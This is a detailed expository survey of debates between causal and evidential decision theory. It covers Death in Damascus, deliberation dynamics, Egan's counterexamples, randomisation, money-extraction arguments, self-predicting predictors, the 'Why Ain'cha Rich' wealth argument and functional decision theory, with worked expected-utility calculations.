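In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing pays $1,000 more whatever the predictor has forecast, so a follower of CDT doesn't need to know how likely she is to two-box. Some other problems have no act that does better whatever the forecast. Gibbard and Harper took one from an old story. A man runs into Death at a market in Damascus, and Death tells him, "I am coming for you tomorrow." The man flees overnight to Aleppo, where he finds Death waiting. Death says he was surprised to see the man in Damascus, because their appointment was in Aleppo.

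In the philosophers' version, Death predicts which city the agent will be in and goes there. Suppose his predictions are 90% accurate for both cities and the agent can't influence them. She values survival at 1,000 and death at 0, and travelling to Aleppo lowers the value of either outcome by 100.

| | Death is in Damascus | Death is in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | 0 | 1,000 |
| Go to Aleppo | 900 | −100 |

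Neither act dominates. The evidential expected utilities are:

Staying: 0.1 × 1,000 + 0.9 × 0 = 100

Going: 0.1 × 900 + 0.9 × (−100) = 0

So staying is the one best choice under EDT. Death will probably find her in either city, and staying saves her the cost of the journey.

CDT needs her credence that Death is in Aleppo, and this depends on how likely she thinks she is to go there herself. If her act credence in going is x, her credence that Death is in Aleppo is 0.9x + 0.1(1 − x), or 0.1 + 0.8x. The causal expected utilities are therefore:

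Staying: 1,000 × (0.1 + 0.8x) = 100 + 800x

Going: 1,000 × (0.9 − 0.8x) − 100 = 800 − 800x

| Credence that she will go | Staying | Going |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 800 |
| 0.4375 | 450 | 450 |
| 1 | 900 | 0 |

If she is sure that she will stay, she should go, and vice versa. The two acts tie only when she is 43.75 per cent confident that she will go. According to *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, CDT seems to rule out both acts, even though they are her only options.

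### Deliberating to a balance

The usual causalist response comes from Skyrms's work on deliberation. In his model, an agent who finds that going looks better becomes only a little more confident that she will go. She then adjusts her credence about where Death is and calculates again.

In *No Regrets*, Arntzenius (2008) builds a version of CDT on this model. His agent compares each act with the status quo, which is the average value of her acts, weighted by how confident she currently is that she will perform each one. She then raises her total credence in the acts worth more than this average and lowers her total credence in the others. Suppose she starts 20 per cent confident of going to Aleppo. Staying is then worth 260, going is worth 640 and the average is 336, so she becomes more confident of going. If she had started at 60 per cent, staying would be worth 580 and going 320, so her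 confidence would fall. If she adjusts in small enough steps, her confidence ends up at 43.75 per cent from either starting point.

Arntzenius shows that such a resting point exists in every problem with finitely many acts and states, provided that small changes in her credences lead to only small changes in how she revises them. Her revision rule is then a continuous map from the set of her possible credences to itself, and by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, such a map leaves at least one of those credences unchanged.

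The theorem doesn't determine which city she should be in. Arntzenius tentatively holds that being rational just means ending deliberation with the resting credences. On this view, decision theory evaluates her credences about her acts and not the acts themselves, which he admits is odd. Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, objects that in many such cases the proposal relies on a wrong way of calculating expected utilities, and tentatively defends an alternative that Joyce proposed in 2012.

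Harper (2022), in *Decision Dynamics and Rational Choice*, sets out Joyce's argument, which starts from the principle that an agent shouldn't act on a calculation until it reflects all the relevant evidence freely available to her. A blackjack player who asks for another card without looking at the one she already holds breaks this rule. When the agent finds that going looks better, she also gains evidence about what she will do, and therefore about where Death is. So she has to keep recalculating until the result no longer changes her credences. At that point staying and going are worth 450 each, and she may do either.

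On Joyce's view, CDT has a consistent answer to Death in Damascus but no single best choice. He later called the last step "picking", as when a shopper takes one of two identical tins.

Whichever city she picks, she will regret it. Once she has decided on Aleppo, she will be 90 per cent confident that Death is there and wish that she had stayed. Joyce replies that her own decision will produce the belief behind this regret. While she is picking, her credence that Death is in Aleppo is only 0.45, and she knows that her decision can't move him, so she doesn't yet trust what she will believe later. This is the weakest part of his account, because her later belief reflects one more relevant fact, her decision, and people normally have reason to defer to their better-informed future selves.

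### Egan's cases

Many causalists took up deliberation in response to a 2007 paper by Andy Egan, which offered several counterexamples to CDT. In the best known, Paul can press a button that will kill all psychopaths. He would like a world without them, but he would much rather live with them than die, and he is confident that only a psychopath would press the button.

Arntzenius supplies figures. Pressing is worth 10 to Paul if he isn't a psychopath and −100 if he is, and not pressing is worth 0. He thinks it 1 per cent likely that he is a psychopath, but 90 per cent likely if he presses and certain not to be so if he doesn't. Before he deliberates, the causal value of pressing is

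0.01 × (−100) + 0.99 × 10 = 8.9

so CDT seems to tell him to press. Once he has decided to press, the value is

0.9 × (−100) + 0.1 × 10 = −89

and not pressing looks far better. EDT uses the second figure from the start and tells him not to press. Egan thinks pretty much everyone will agree that pressing is irrational.

If Paul deliberates in small steps, he stops when pressing and not pressing are both worth 0. He is then 1/11 (about 9 per cent) confident that he is a psychopath and about 10 per cent confident that he will press. (Arntzenius gives 9/110 and 10/110, but at those credences pressing would still be worth 1.) So a causalist who accepts the deliberation model can deny that CDT tells Paul to press the button. But if she also accepts Joyce's view about picking, she has to say that Paul is permitted to press it, and Egan meant readers to find that irrational too.

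Joyce discusses a variant of another of Egan's cases, in which a citizen wonders whether to shoot a despot. A successful shot is worth 10, a miss is worth −30 because the despot will take revenge, and not shooting is worth 0. One person in five has a brain lesion that steadies the nerve but makes the hand shake. Of those with the lesion, 80 per cent shoot, and all of them miss. Of those without it, 10 per cent shoot, and all of them hit. At first shooting is worth 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2. But two-thirds of the people who shoot have the lesion, so as the citizen becomes more inclined to shoot, she becomes more confident that she has the lesion and would miss. Deliberation ends when her credence in having the lesion reaches 0.25, where shooting and not shooting are worth the same. Her credence that she will shoot is then about 0.32.

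Joyce answers the complaint that shooting still seems irrational by citing decades of psychology research in which people made systematic errors about choices, even after reflection. Harper adds that readers may be unable to put aside their moral objections to killing. Both points weaken the appeal to intuition, but neither shows that shooting is reasonable. Death in Damascus is a better test of the theory because nobody else gets hurt. In that case, the causalist must say that paying 100 to flee is just as reasonable as staying, even though the agent expects Death to find her in either city.

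Others have changed the theory instead. In *Gandalf's Solution to the Newcomb Problem*, Wedgwood finds Egan's counterexamples compelling and proposes a new theory that accommodates them while staying as close to CDT as possible.

### Problems with two stable answers

Death goes where he expects the agent to be. A more helpful predictor would have the opposite effect on deliberation. Suppose the agent can take the left box or the right box. The predictor, again with an accuracy of 0.9, puts $1,000 in the left box if it forecasts that she will take that one, and $500 in the right box if it forecasts that one. It leaves the other box empty. If a dollar is worth one unit of utility, the causal values are:

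| Credence that she will take the left box | Left box | Right box |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 450 |
| 0.29 | 333 | 333 |
| 1 | 900 | 50 |

Now the more confident an agent is that she will take a box, the better taking it looks to her. She ends up taking the left box if she starts out more than about 29 per cent confident that she will, and the right box if she starts out less confident. If she starts exactly at the tie, she stays there, but the slightest inclination either way will grow. EDT favours the left box wherever she starts, because its evidential value is 900 and the right box's is 450.

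In *CDT for reflective agents*, Schwarz distinguishes three views about which stable answers are acceptable: all of them, only those the agent could reach by some suitable process of deliberation, or only the best. The first view permits both boxes. On the second, two agents with the same desires and the same information about the predictor may have to choose differently because they began with different hunches about themselves. Schwarz prefers the third view, as does Arntzenius, who says that an ideally rational person is always at a resting point at least as good as any other.

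The third view gives one best choice here, the left box. But to compare the resting points, the agent has to use their evidential values, 900 for the left box and 450 for the right. Suppose she is already certain that she will take the right box. By her present credences, the left box is worth only 100 and the right box 450, so ordinary CDT gives her no reason to switch. A causalist who tells her that she should have settled on the left box concedes a lot to EDT, because this lets her prefer one state of mind to another for what it indicates about a forecast she can't influence.

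Sometimes the best resting point leaves the agent undecided. In another example from *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, she may take one of three boxes, and their contents in pounds depend on a very reliable forecast:

| | Forecast: red | Forecast: green | Forecast: transparent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red box | 120 | 90 | 100 |
| Green box | 130 | 70 | 100 |
| Transparent box | 100 | 100 | 100 |

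If she thinks the three forecasts are equally likely, the red box looks best, at about 103. If she settles on red, the green box looks better, and if she settles on green, both other boxes look better. Only the transparent box is ratifiable. But if she is two-thirds confident that she will take the red box and one-third confident that she will take the green, each is worth 110, more than the transparent box. A follower of EDT takes the red box and expects about 120.

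Anil Gupta devised a similar case, in which cigar smokers would do better with cigarettes, cigarette smokers would do better with cigars, and both would do worse if they gave up smoking. Giving up is the only ratifiable option, but anyone inclined to smoke has excellent evidence that it would be the worst option for her. Egan had been tempted to add ratifiability to CDT, but decided against it because of this case.

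### What tossing a coin changes

An agent who can't settle on an act might leave the decision to chance. Suppose the agent in Damascus has a fair coin that Death can't predict. If she flips it to choose the city, she has an even chance of surviving and an even chance of paying for the journey, so flipping the coin is worth 500 − 50 = 450.

Under EDT, she should pay up to 350 to use the coin, since the better of her other options is worth only 100. But at the causalist's resting point, staying and going are already worth 450 each, so under CDT she shouldn't pay anything. Ahmed regards this as an embarrassment for CDT. In his version, Death is a perfect predictor, and under CDT the agent should still refuse the coin at any price, though she is certain to die without it.

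Joyce replies that she would be paying for something she already has. She is certain that whichever city she chooses will be the wrong one, but she doesn't yet know which she will choose. Given what she knows while deciding, she has an even chance of survival in either city, and the coin would not improve it. Harper, who had long defended ratifiability, finds this nearly convincing but says he would still be unwilling to pick either city against a perfectly reliable predictor.

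His reluctance is understandable. If Death's predictions are 90% accurate, an agent who picks for herself expects to survive with probability 0.1. She believes this even at the resting point, where CDT gives her about a half chance of surviving in either city. Joyce himself describes a case in which she should pay for the coin because it is offered before she faces the choice. At that stage she treats her later decision as she would anyone else's, and expects Death to foresee it. Once she has to choose, however, she should refuse to pay even a penny for the coin.

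Gibbard pointed out in 1992 that a causalist has no special reason to randomise. If an agent knows she is adopting the balanced mixture, each act in it has the same value as the mixture, so she may just as well perform either act outright.

Randomising causes a different problem in Newcomb's case, which explains why Nozick ruled it out. A follower of EDT who can set her probability of one-boxing as finely as she likes may have no best choice. Suppose the predictor foresees that probability exactly and fills the opaque box only if it is above one half. If she one-boxes with probability 0.51, she is sure of the million and has a 49 per cent chance of another $1,000, for an average of $1,000,490. With probability 0.501, the average is $1,000,499. She can always improve on any probability above one half by moving closer to one half, but at exactly one half the box is empty.

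Nozick stipulates that the predictor leaves the opaque box empty whenever it foresees a random choice. The agent then can't get more than $1,000 by randomising, so one-boxing outright is again EDT's best choice. CDT recommends two-boxing with or without the stipulation.

### An offer that costs causalists money

*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a seller who profits from predicting what a buyer will do. She offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. Yesterday she put $3 in each box that she predicted he wouldn't buy. Both think her prediction is right with probability 0.75, whatever he does. He cares only about his average winnings, and for now he has no way of choosing at random.

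A box that he buys contains $3 with probability 0.25, so he expects to lose:

0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25

EDT therefore tells him to buy nothing. CDT tells him to buy a box, by the following argument:

1. Let p₀, p₁ and p₂ be his credences that she predicted he would buy nothing, the first box or the second box. They add up to 1.
2. The first box contains money unless she predicted he would buy it, so his credence that it is full is p₀ + p₂. For the second box it is p₀ + p₁.
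3. These two credences add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one of them is one half or more.
4. The causal value of buying that box is at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50, which is better than buying nothing.

Deliberation doesn't help the buyer, because this argument applies whatever his credences are. Even if he ends up evenly divided between the boxes, each still seems worth more than its price. As soon as he has paid, he agrees with the seller that his box is probably empty.

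A causalist can object that the $0.25 loss is an evidential expectation, the quantity in dispute. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore add an earlier choice that leads to a guaranteed loss. On Monday, after making her prediction, the seller offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. The buyer can't bind himself to refuse the boxes on Tuesday. He knows he will follow CDT then and buy one, and on Monday he expects that purchase to lose him $0.25. So he pays the $0.20, although he could keep all his money by turning down both offers. This is a Dutch book, a series of deals that an agent accepts one by one although together they guarantee a loss.

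The seller needs to predict the buyer only slightly better than chance, which answers causalists who might object that nobody could predict him well enough. If she can predict which box he will buy 51 per cent of the time, she makes an average profit by putting between $2 and about $2.04 in the other. People aren't very good at being unpredictable, even when they try. By October 2020, an online program that plays rock-paper-scissors had played about 2.2 million rounds against people and won 61 per cent more often than it lost. If the buyer is a deterministic computer program, a seller who has its source code can predict it perfectly.

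A buyer with a coin that the seller can't predict can choose a box at random and make a profit on average. But CDT never strictly prefers tossing the coin, so he can follow CDT without tossing it. The seller can also discourage him by emptying both boxes if she sees him toss it. Tossing the coin to choose a box would then cause him to lose his dollar, so CDT advises against it.

Another causal reply is that people can reasonably view a choice differently at different times. Followers of CDT would pay to commit to one-boxing before the predictor examines them, but would take both boxes if they hadn't committed. When both boxes are transparent, evidentialists would likewise pay to commit to one-boxing before they see the contents but not afterwards. Oesterheld and Conitzer accept both patterns because the agent's situation changes in between. In the first case she loses her influence over the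 prediction, and in the second she sees what is in the boxes. But for the buyer, the only change between Monday and Tuesday is that a future choice becomes a present one.

They also consider repairs to CDT. In one, the buyer follows on Tuesday whatever plan he would have committed himself to on Monday. He would then refuse to pay the $0.20, but the repair makes no difference when Tuesday's sale is the only decision. It may also make his choices depend on trivial earlier ones. For example, he might decide on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, have his brain scanned by a predictor on Friday, and face Newcomb's problem on Saturday. He would take one box, because that is the plan he would have made on Thursday. Without the decision about the peppermint, his first decision would come after the scan, and he would take both boxes.

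A more promising repair gives the buyer a range of credences instead of a single set. He judges each option by the credences that make it look worst. For each box, some credences make it probably empty, so he buys nothing. In Newcomb's problem he still takes both boxes, since two-boxing dominates. The same rule gives a definite answer in Death in Damascus. If the agent considers every act credence from 0 to 1, staying is worth at least 100 and going may be worth as little as 0, so she stays. But this reasoning is extremely cautious, and it requires more than maximising expected utility with one set of credences. Solomon's *Risk averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated* also appeals to caution, combining the deliberation model with a theory of rational risk aversion.

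Oesterheld and Conitzer call the single offer "a devastating counterexample" to orthodox CDT. The Monday version is more damaging, because a causalist can dispute an expected loss but not a $0.20 payment that the buyer could have avoided.

### A predictor that uses the agent's own credences

So far EDT has usually had a single answer, because the predictors respond to what the agent does. Hoang describes a predictor that responds to what the agent believes she will do. He proves that an agent who gives every option a nonzero probability can face a problem with n options in which she assigns probability at least 1 − 1/n to choosing badly.

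The agent must take one of n opaque boxes, and only one of them contains a prize. The predictor has all her evidence and started with the same credences, so it can work out how likely she thinks she is to take each box. The proof has four steps:

1. Her credences in taking the n boxes add up to 1. They can't all be greater than 1/n, so at least one box has a credence of 1/n or less.
2. The predictor puts the prize in the first such box.
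3. She knows the predictor's rule and her own credences, so she knows where the prize is. Taking any other box would be a bad choice.
4. Her credence that she will take the box with the prize is at most 1/n, so her credence that she will choose badly is at least 1 − 1/n.

For example, suppose there are three boxes and her credences in taking them are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The prize is in the second box, because that is the first one whose credence is one-third or less, so she expects to miss it with probability 0.7. The result is almost the same if she is very confident, rather than certain, that the predictor works this way.

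EDT and CDT agree that the second box is the best choice in this example. But she can't be confident of taking it, because if she were, the prize would be in another box.

How serious this is depends on when the predictor acts. If it uses her credences at noon and then closes the boxes, she can work out where the prize is and take it a minute later. The theorem then implies only that, at noon, she couldn't both have known where the prize was and have been sure that she would choose rationally.

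If the predictor keeps moving the prize as her credences change, she may never reach a decision that she can endorse. Suppose there are two boxes, and the prize is in the first if her credence in taking that box is one half or less, and in the second if it is higher. Whatever her credence is, she then has reason to change it. This doesn't contradict Arntzenius's result, which assumes that small changes in her credences have small effects. He argues that no physical predictor could respond in sudden jumps, because the laws of physics are probably continuous. A real machine could still come very close to responding that way.

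Hoang notes that the theorem doesn't apply to AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, because in that model the agent's surroundings can't respond to the agent's uncertainty about its own acts. Critics consider this unrealistic, since any actual agent is part of the world it acts in.

### Can an agent predict her own choice while making it?

Hoang's theorem and the deliberation model both require the agent to have credences about which act she will choose. Levi and Spohn rule out such credences during deliberation, which Levi puts as "deliberation crowds out prediction".

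One of their reasons is that an agent's bets on her own acts don't show how likely she thinks those acts are. The odds at which a person would bet on rain are a fair guide to how likely she thinks rain is. But if someone offers the agent in Damascus a bet that she will go to Aleppo, she can win it by going, so whether she accepts depends on how much she minds going.

Joyce and Alan Hájek are among those who think act credences are legitimate. Their side can answer that offering the bet changes what the agent has reason to do, so it shows only that these credences are hard to measure, not that she lacks them. People do seem to have them. Someone choosing between jobs in two cities may think it 80 per cent likely that she will take the one in Boston, and start looking at flats there before she has decided. It would be strange if she lost this opinion whenever she thought about the decision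 and got it back when she stopped.

If Levi and Spohn are right, Hoang's predictor has no credences to use, and the deliberation model can't start. The agent in Damascus could still have a credence q that Death is in Aleppo, perhaps based on where he has waited for other people. Staying would then be worth 1,000q and going 900 − 1,000q. CDT would have one best choice unless q was exactly 0.45, and the answer wouldn't change as she deliberated.

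But she would face the same difficulty as soon as she had decided, because Levi and Spohn don't deny that she can then predict what she will do. If q is 0.3, under CDT she should go to Aleppo. Once she has set out, she is 90 per cent confident that Death is waiting there, so under CDT she should turn back if she still can without penalty.

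## Does the greater wealth of one-boxers show that they choose better?

Suppose a thousand followers of EDT and a thousand followers of CDT face Newcomb's problem with a predictor that is 90% accurate. The EDT followers will take home about $900,000 each on average, and the CDT followers about $101,000. Causalists don't dispute these figures. One-boxers taunt them with the question that Lewis used as the title of a 1981 paper, *Why Ain'cha Rich?*

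Ahmed and the philosopher Huw Price turned the taunt into an argument in 2012. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, sets it out in four steps:

1. One-boxing has a higher average return than two-boxing.
2. Everyone can see that it does.
3. So one-boxing foreseeably does better.
4. So CDT commits anyone facing the problem to the foreseeably worse option.

The second step rules out luck as an explanation for one-boxers' greater wealth. A lottery winner may have made a bad bet, but in Newcomb's problem both sides can predict which group will end up richer before anyone chooses.

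### Better boxes or better choices

Lewis replies that the two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million. Their opaque boxes were already empty, and "the riches were reserved for the irrational". He calls the million a "pre-reward", because one-boxing doesn't cause the predictor to pay it. In 1999, Joyce went further and said that a one-boxer "made an irrational choice that cost her $1,000".

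In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, Wells argues that unequal opportunities explain one-boxers' greater wealth better than good and bad choices do. He illustrates this with a game called Bluecomb, in which an observer puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box for people who seem to have blue eyes. Blue has blue eyes and takes only the opaque box, while Green has green eyes and takes both boxes. Blue usually wins $1,000,000 and Green usually wins $1,000, but Blue is rich because of her eyes, and she would have won $1,000 more each time by taking both boxes. Wells then replaces eye colour with a neural property that one-boxers tend to have and that a brain scan can detect, which turns the game into Newcomb's problem. He argues that the same explanation applies there.

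But Blue knows her eye colour, so her choice gives her no evidence about what is in the box, and even EDT advises her to take both boxes. A participant in Newcomb's problem, by contrast, doesn't know whether she has the neural property, and her choice is evidence about it. Bluecomb shows that people who choose worse can end up richer, but an evidentialist can deny that this happens in Newcomb's problem.

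Elga's (2019) one-act play *Newcomb University* makes each side's advice look absurd. Professor Causey keeps putting his finger into special electrical outlets and getting a shock. Each outlet scans the brain of anyone who approaches and predicts whether they will touch it. If it predicts a touch, it shocks them either way, but the shock is worse if they don't touch it. If it predicts no touch, it doesn't shock them, and it plays a pleasant melody if they touch it. Touching is better whichever it predicts, so Causey touches every outlet. Nobody has ever heard the melody, and visitors who walk past don't get shocked.

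In the next scene, Professor Evidentia prepares to fire a stun gun at a visitor, for the visitor's own good. Last week, a device predicted whether she would fire, and it gave the visitor twenty shocks if it predicted that she wouldn't. Firing is therefore evidence that the visitor will have had one shock in total instead of twenty. The visitor remembers last week and offers to say what happened, but Evidentia covers her ears. If she knew, EDT would imply that she shouldn't fire, and the device would probably have predicted this and given the visitor the twenty shocks.

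The two situations have the same structure, so a person who condemns Causey's choice should approve of Evidentia's, and vice versa. Elga thinks the details of the stories mislead us in at least one case, perhaps because we suspect that the outlets are ordinary, and he doesn't conclude that both theories are wrong. Defenders of either theory therefore need to explain why the opposite answer is tempting. The wealth argument is persuasive in the same way as the sight of visitors walking past the outlets unharmed, and the second scene is a reason not to rely on that argument alone.

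### What counts as the same choice

Evidentialists answer that one-boxers and two-boxers face the same choice, so comparing their winnings is fair. Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* develops this answer in a dialogue between Erica, who takes one box, and Chloe, who takes both. Chloe reminds Erica of an earlier game in which both boxes were transparent. Their friend Fred saw $1,000,000 in one box and left the $1,000 in the other. Erica saw that one box was empty and took both. Fred ended up richer, but Erica agrees that he chose badly.

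Erica replies that Fred had different evidence. She and Ahmed hold that two people face the same choice only if they have the same options, evidence, probabilities and desires. Erica and Chloe shared all of these, so Erica thinks Chloe's lower expected return does count against her.

In his blog post *Why Ain'cha Rich*, Schwarz instead treats two people as facing the same choice only if the relevant facts outside their control are the same, including what is in the opaque box. Two-boxers then always get $1,000 more than one-boxers who face the same choice. He imagines a host who offers followers of CDT a five-star menu and followers of EDT a choice between rotten rat meat and stale bread. The followers of CDT would eat better, but that obviously wouldn't support CDT.

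Ahmed objects that nobody can justify holding the boxes' contents fixed without assuming that CDT is right. Schwarz agrees, but says that Ahmed's way of counting also assumes EDT. If the test is expected return given the agent's evidence, including the evidence that her act provides, it is EDT's formula. So average winnings alone can't show which theory is right.

In *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, Ahmed (2019) tries to break the deadlock by arguing against the claim that two-boxers had no opportunity to get the million. He adapts a type of example that Harry Frankfurt introduced to the free will debate, in which an onlooker ensures that a person can't do otherwise.

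Jones can press button M, which pays nothing, or button O, which pays $1,000. A chip in his brain looks for a pattern that always appears before anyone chooses M. If it finds the pattern, an onlooker called Black reprograms the machine so that either button pays an extra $1,000,000. Jones presses O, the pattern never appears, and he gets $1,000. Ahmed argues that Jones had an opportunity to get the million. Jones had an opportunity to press M, because nobody was stopping him, and under Black's arrangement he had no opportunity to press M without getting the million.

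This argument is only for people who already accept that Frankfurt's onlookers take away opportunities. A causalist could also reply that Jones couldn't have pressed M, because his brain never showed the necessary pattern. But this reply would be awkward for her, because she wants to say that Jones chose rationally between two options that were open to him.

### Cases where EDT earns less

The wealth argument would be more persuasive if EDT agents always earned more, but they seem to earn less in some games. In one by Arntzenius, the Yankees beat the Red Sox 90 per cent of the time. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, while a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before she bets, a perfect predictor tells the agent whether she will win.

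Betting on the Red Sox pays more if the bettor knows she will win and costs less if she knows she will lose, so EDT always favours the Red Sox, for an average loss of 70 cents. CDT favours the Yankees, for an average gain of 70 cents. Ahmed and Price (2011) object in *Arntzenius on "Why ain'cha rich?"* that the story is subtly incoherent and that it averages over the wrong set of acts.

Wells designed a different game to give everyone equal opportunities. A fair coin determines whether a box contains a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 invoice. The agent can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it. A predictor has forecast which she will do and has set a light as follows:

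- On, if the box contains the cheque and the forecast is that she will take it for free.
- Off, if the box contains the invoice and the forecast is that she will pay.
- On or off at random in the other two cases.

She can look at the light before choosing, or pay $2,000 to avoid seeing it. If the predictor is perfect, the evidential values after looking are:

| Light | Pay $3,000 for the box | Take the box for free |
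|---|---|---|
| On | 3,000 | 2,667 |
| Off | −3,667 | −4,000 |

A follower of EDT who looks will pay for the box whatever she sees. The box is worth $1,000 on average, so she expects to lose $2,000 by looking. She therefore pays $2,000 not to look, takes the box for free, and loses $1,000 on average. A follower of CDT looks, takes the box for free, and gains $1,000 on average.

Ahmed defends EDT against Wells in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere*. According to Weatherson, Ahmed argues that the two agents start with different evidence, since one knows she will follow EDT at the second stage and the other knows she will follow CDT. Weatherson replies that the same is true of Newcomb's problem, where an agent who follows CDT expects an empty box and one who follows EDT expects a full one. If this difference makes Wells's comparison unfair, it makes the original wealth argument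 unfair too.

Weatherson also has a game that avoids this dispute. The agent sees how a coin landed and announces "Up" or "Down". A predictor who has forecast her strategy then tries to guess how the coin landed. Everyone should say "Up" after heads. After tails, EDT favours "Down", which reveals that the coin landed tails, while the version of CDT that Gallow defends favours "Up", which hides it. Followers of EDT average 42 units and followers of Gallow's theory 127. Most of the difference comes from a prize of 400 for fooling the predictor after heads. If that prize were below 60, followers of EDT would earn more. But the size of the prize doesn't affect what either theory recommends after tails, the only case where they disagree.

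Weatherson concludes that evidentialists can't consistently use average wealth to defend evidential decision theory (EDT), since by that test its followers do better in some games and worse in others. He doesn't reject EDT on these grounds.

### Acts, dispositions and theories

Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, compares the dispute to an experiment whose result depends on what the experimenter varies. There are at least three possibilities:

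| What the experimenter varies | What stays fixed | Who earns more |
|---|---|---|
| The act | The contents of the box | Two-boxers, by $1,000 |
| One agent's disposition, before the forecast | The way the predictor works | One-boxers, if the predictor detects dispositions well enough |
| The decision theory that a whole population follows | The way the predictor works | It depends on how much the theory influences the forecast |

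The raw figures of $900,000 and $101,000 come from comparing people who chose differently and may also have differed in many other ways, not from any of these experiments.

Followers of CDT accept that the greater wealth of one-boxers shows that it is better to be disposed to take one box. Suppose that on Monday an agent can bind herself to take one box, and that on Tuesday the predictor examines her and detects whether she is bound with an accuracy of 0.9. Her commitment influences the forecast, so on Monday her expected payoff under CDT is $900,000 if she binds herself and $101,000 if she stays free and later takes both boxes. Under CDT, she should therefore pay up to $799,000 to bind herself. On Wednesday, after the forecast has been made, she should pay any amount less than $1,000 to be free again. These recommendations are consistent because by Wednesday she can no longer influence the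 forecast.

The philosopher David Gauthier held that a disposition is rational if no other would give the agent more utility. To conclude that one-boxing is rational, we also need the premise that it is rational to act on a disposition that was rational to acquire. Causalists reject this premise. If someone is offered a fortune to take a pill that will make her turn down every good offer for a week, she may be wise to take it, but her refusals will still be bad choices.

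### When a decision theory influences the forecast

Sjölander's structural model from June 2026 works out the result for a whole population. He imagines a policymaker who could get everyone to follow the same decision theory, perhaps through education or regulation, and scores each theory by the average payoff that would result.

In his model of Newcomb's problem, background factors such as age and sex can influence an agent's decision theory, her beliefs, her choice and the forecast. Her theory influences her choice and may also influence the forecast directly, perhaps through her eye movements or brain activity. Her choice doesn't influence the forecast, which is made before she chooses.

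With m again as the large prize and n as the small one, let e be the probability of a one-boxing forecast if everyone follows EDT, and c the probability if everyone follows CDT. If EDT recommends one box and CDT two, the average payoffs are:

EDT: e × m

CDT: c × m + n

So EDT earns more exactly when e − c is greater than n/m, or 0.001 with the usual prizes. Three predictors show the difference this makes:

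| What the predictor responds to | e | c | Average under EDT | Average under CDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only age and sex | 0.600 | 0.600 | $600,000 | $601,000 |
| Age, sex and a faint trace of the theory | 0.601 | 0.600 | $601,000 | $601,000 |
| Mostly the theory itself | 0.900 | 0.100 | $900,000 | $101,000 |

In the evidential calculation, the ratio n/m applied to the correlation between choice and forecast, but here it applies to the influence of the theory on the forecast. A predictor can have an excellent record without any such influence. Suppose that older people mostly follow EDT, younger people mostly follow CDT, and the predictor looks only at age. It will do well until the policymaker converts everyone to EDT. It will then still leave the box empty for young people, even though they now take only one box.

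The result assumes that agents are right about the quantities they use to apply their theory. For followers of EDT, the relevant quantity is the correlation between choice and forecast in the population before the policy, and it must be strong enough for EDT to recommend one box. If their theory doesn't influence the forecast, they rely on a correlation that the policy has destroyed. The result also assumes that each agent makes a single choice, independently of the others, and that her theory affects her payoff only through that choice and the forecast.

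The comparison also leaves out theories that tell people to randomise, and Sjölander shows that one of these sometimes beats both EDT and CDT. For example, if the predictor follows the majority of three simulations, a tiny chance of taking both boxes pays slightly more on average than never taking both.

Sjölander proves that CDT does at least as well as EDT when agents' beliefs are correct and a theory affects payoffs only through the acts it recommends. Newcomb's problem is an exception because the theory can also affect the payoff through the predictor's forecast.

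The score is causal because it measures what adopting a theory would bring about. So a policymaker who follows CDT would promote EDT whenever its influence on the forecast exceeds the threshold, for the same reason that she would bind herself on Monday. That is a good argument for teaching people to take one box, but it doesn't show that a person whose box is already full or empty should take only one.

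### Evaluating the decision procedure

Some philosophers want the agent to take this earlier influence into account even when she is in front of the boxes. Spohn, a causalist, argued for this in 2012. In his "reflexive" model, the agent considers the effects of both her acts and the state of mind that produces them, including her beliefs, desires and intentions. In Newcomb's problem, this state of mind influences both her choice and the forecast. If she evaluates a state of mind that leads to one-boxing, she can count the million among its effects, so one-boxing comes out best on causal grounds.

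The main objection is that an agent's intention to take one box can influence the forecast only if she already has it when the predictor examines her. CDT already approves of committing to one box in advance. If she first hears of the problem after the forecast, no intention she forms can influence it.

In *The philosopher's paradox*, Viger, Hoefer and Viger (2019) consider Spohn's reasoning close to their own and compare a decision to a golf swing. The follow-through comes after the ball has left the club, but a golfer who plans to stop at that point will hit the ball badly. They argue that, similarly, a rational person's choice has to fit the psychological make-up that the predictor examined, so she can't treat it as a separate event. But a golfer can plan the whole swing before she starts, whereas a participant may begin to deliberate only after the prediction, when her choice can reveal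 what she was like earlier but can't change that.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed functional decision theory (FDT) in 2017. Its followers ask which output of their decision procedure would have the best results, given that anyone else who runs or accurately models the procedure will get the same output. If the predictor has modelled an agent's procedure, an output of "one box" means that the model gave the same answer and the opaque box is full. FDT therefore recommends one-boxing. It recommends leaving the $1,000 even when both boxes are transparent and the agent can see the million. In that version, followers of FDT usually find the million, while followers of CDT and EDT usually find an empty box, so FDT does better than both when judged by average wealth.

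Schwarz calls some of FDT's recommendations insane. In one of his examples, a woman can pay a blackmailer $1 not to reveal a secret that would ruin her. Under FDT, she should refuse, because blackmailers tend to leave people alone if they can foresee a refusal. That is a good reason to become known as someone who never pays, but she already faces the threat, and refusing will ruin her. Defenders of FDT can answer that its followers will rarely be in this position. Whether that justifies refusing is the same question that divides Gauthier from the causalists.

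In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) also evaluated whole policies. They tested a program that picks the policy with the best worst-case expected payoff. With prizes of 10 and 1, it took one box whenever the predictor's accuracy was above 0.55. This is also EDT's break-even point, and they gave the program the payoffs and the accuracy from the start, so the test doesn't favour one theory of rational choice over another.

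### The remaining disagreement

If the two sides agree on what to score, they have little to dispute except how the predictor works. But they disagree about which score matters to an agent who must choose after the forecast.

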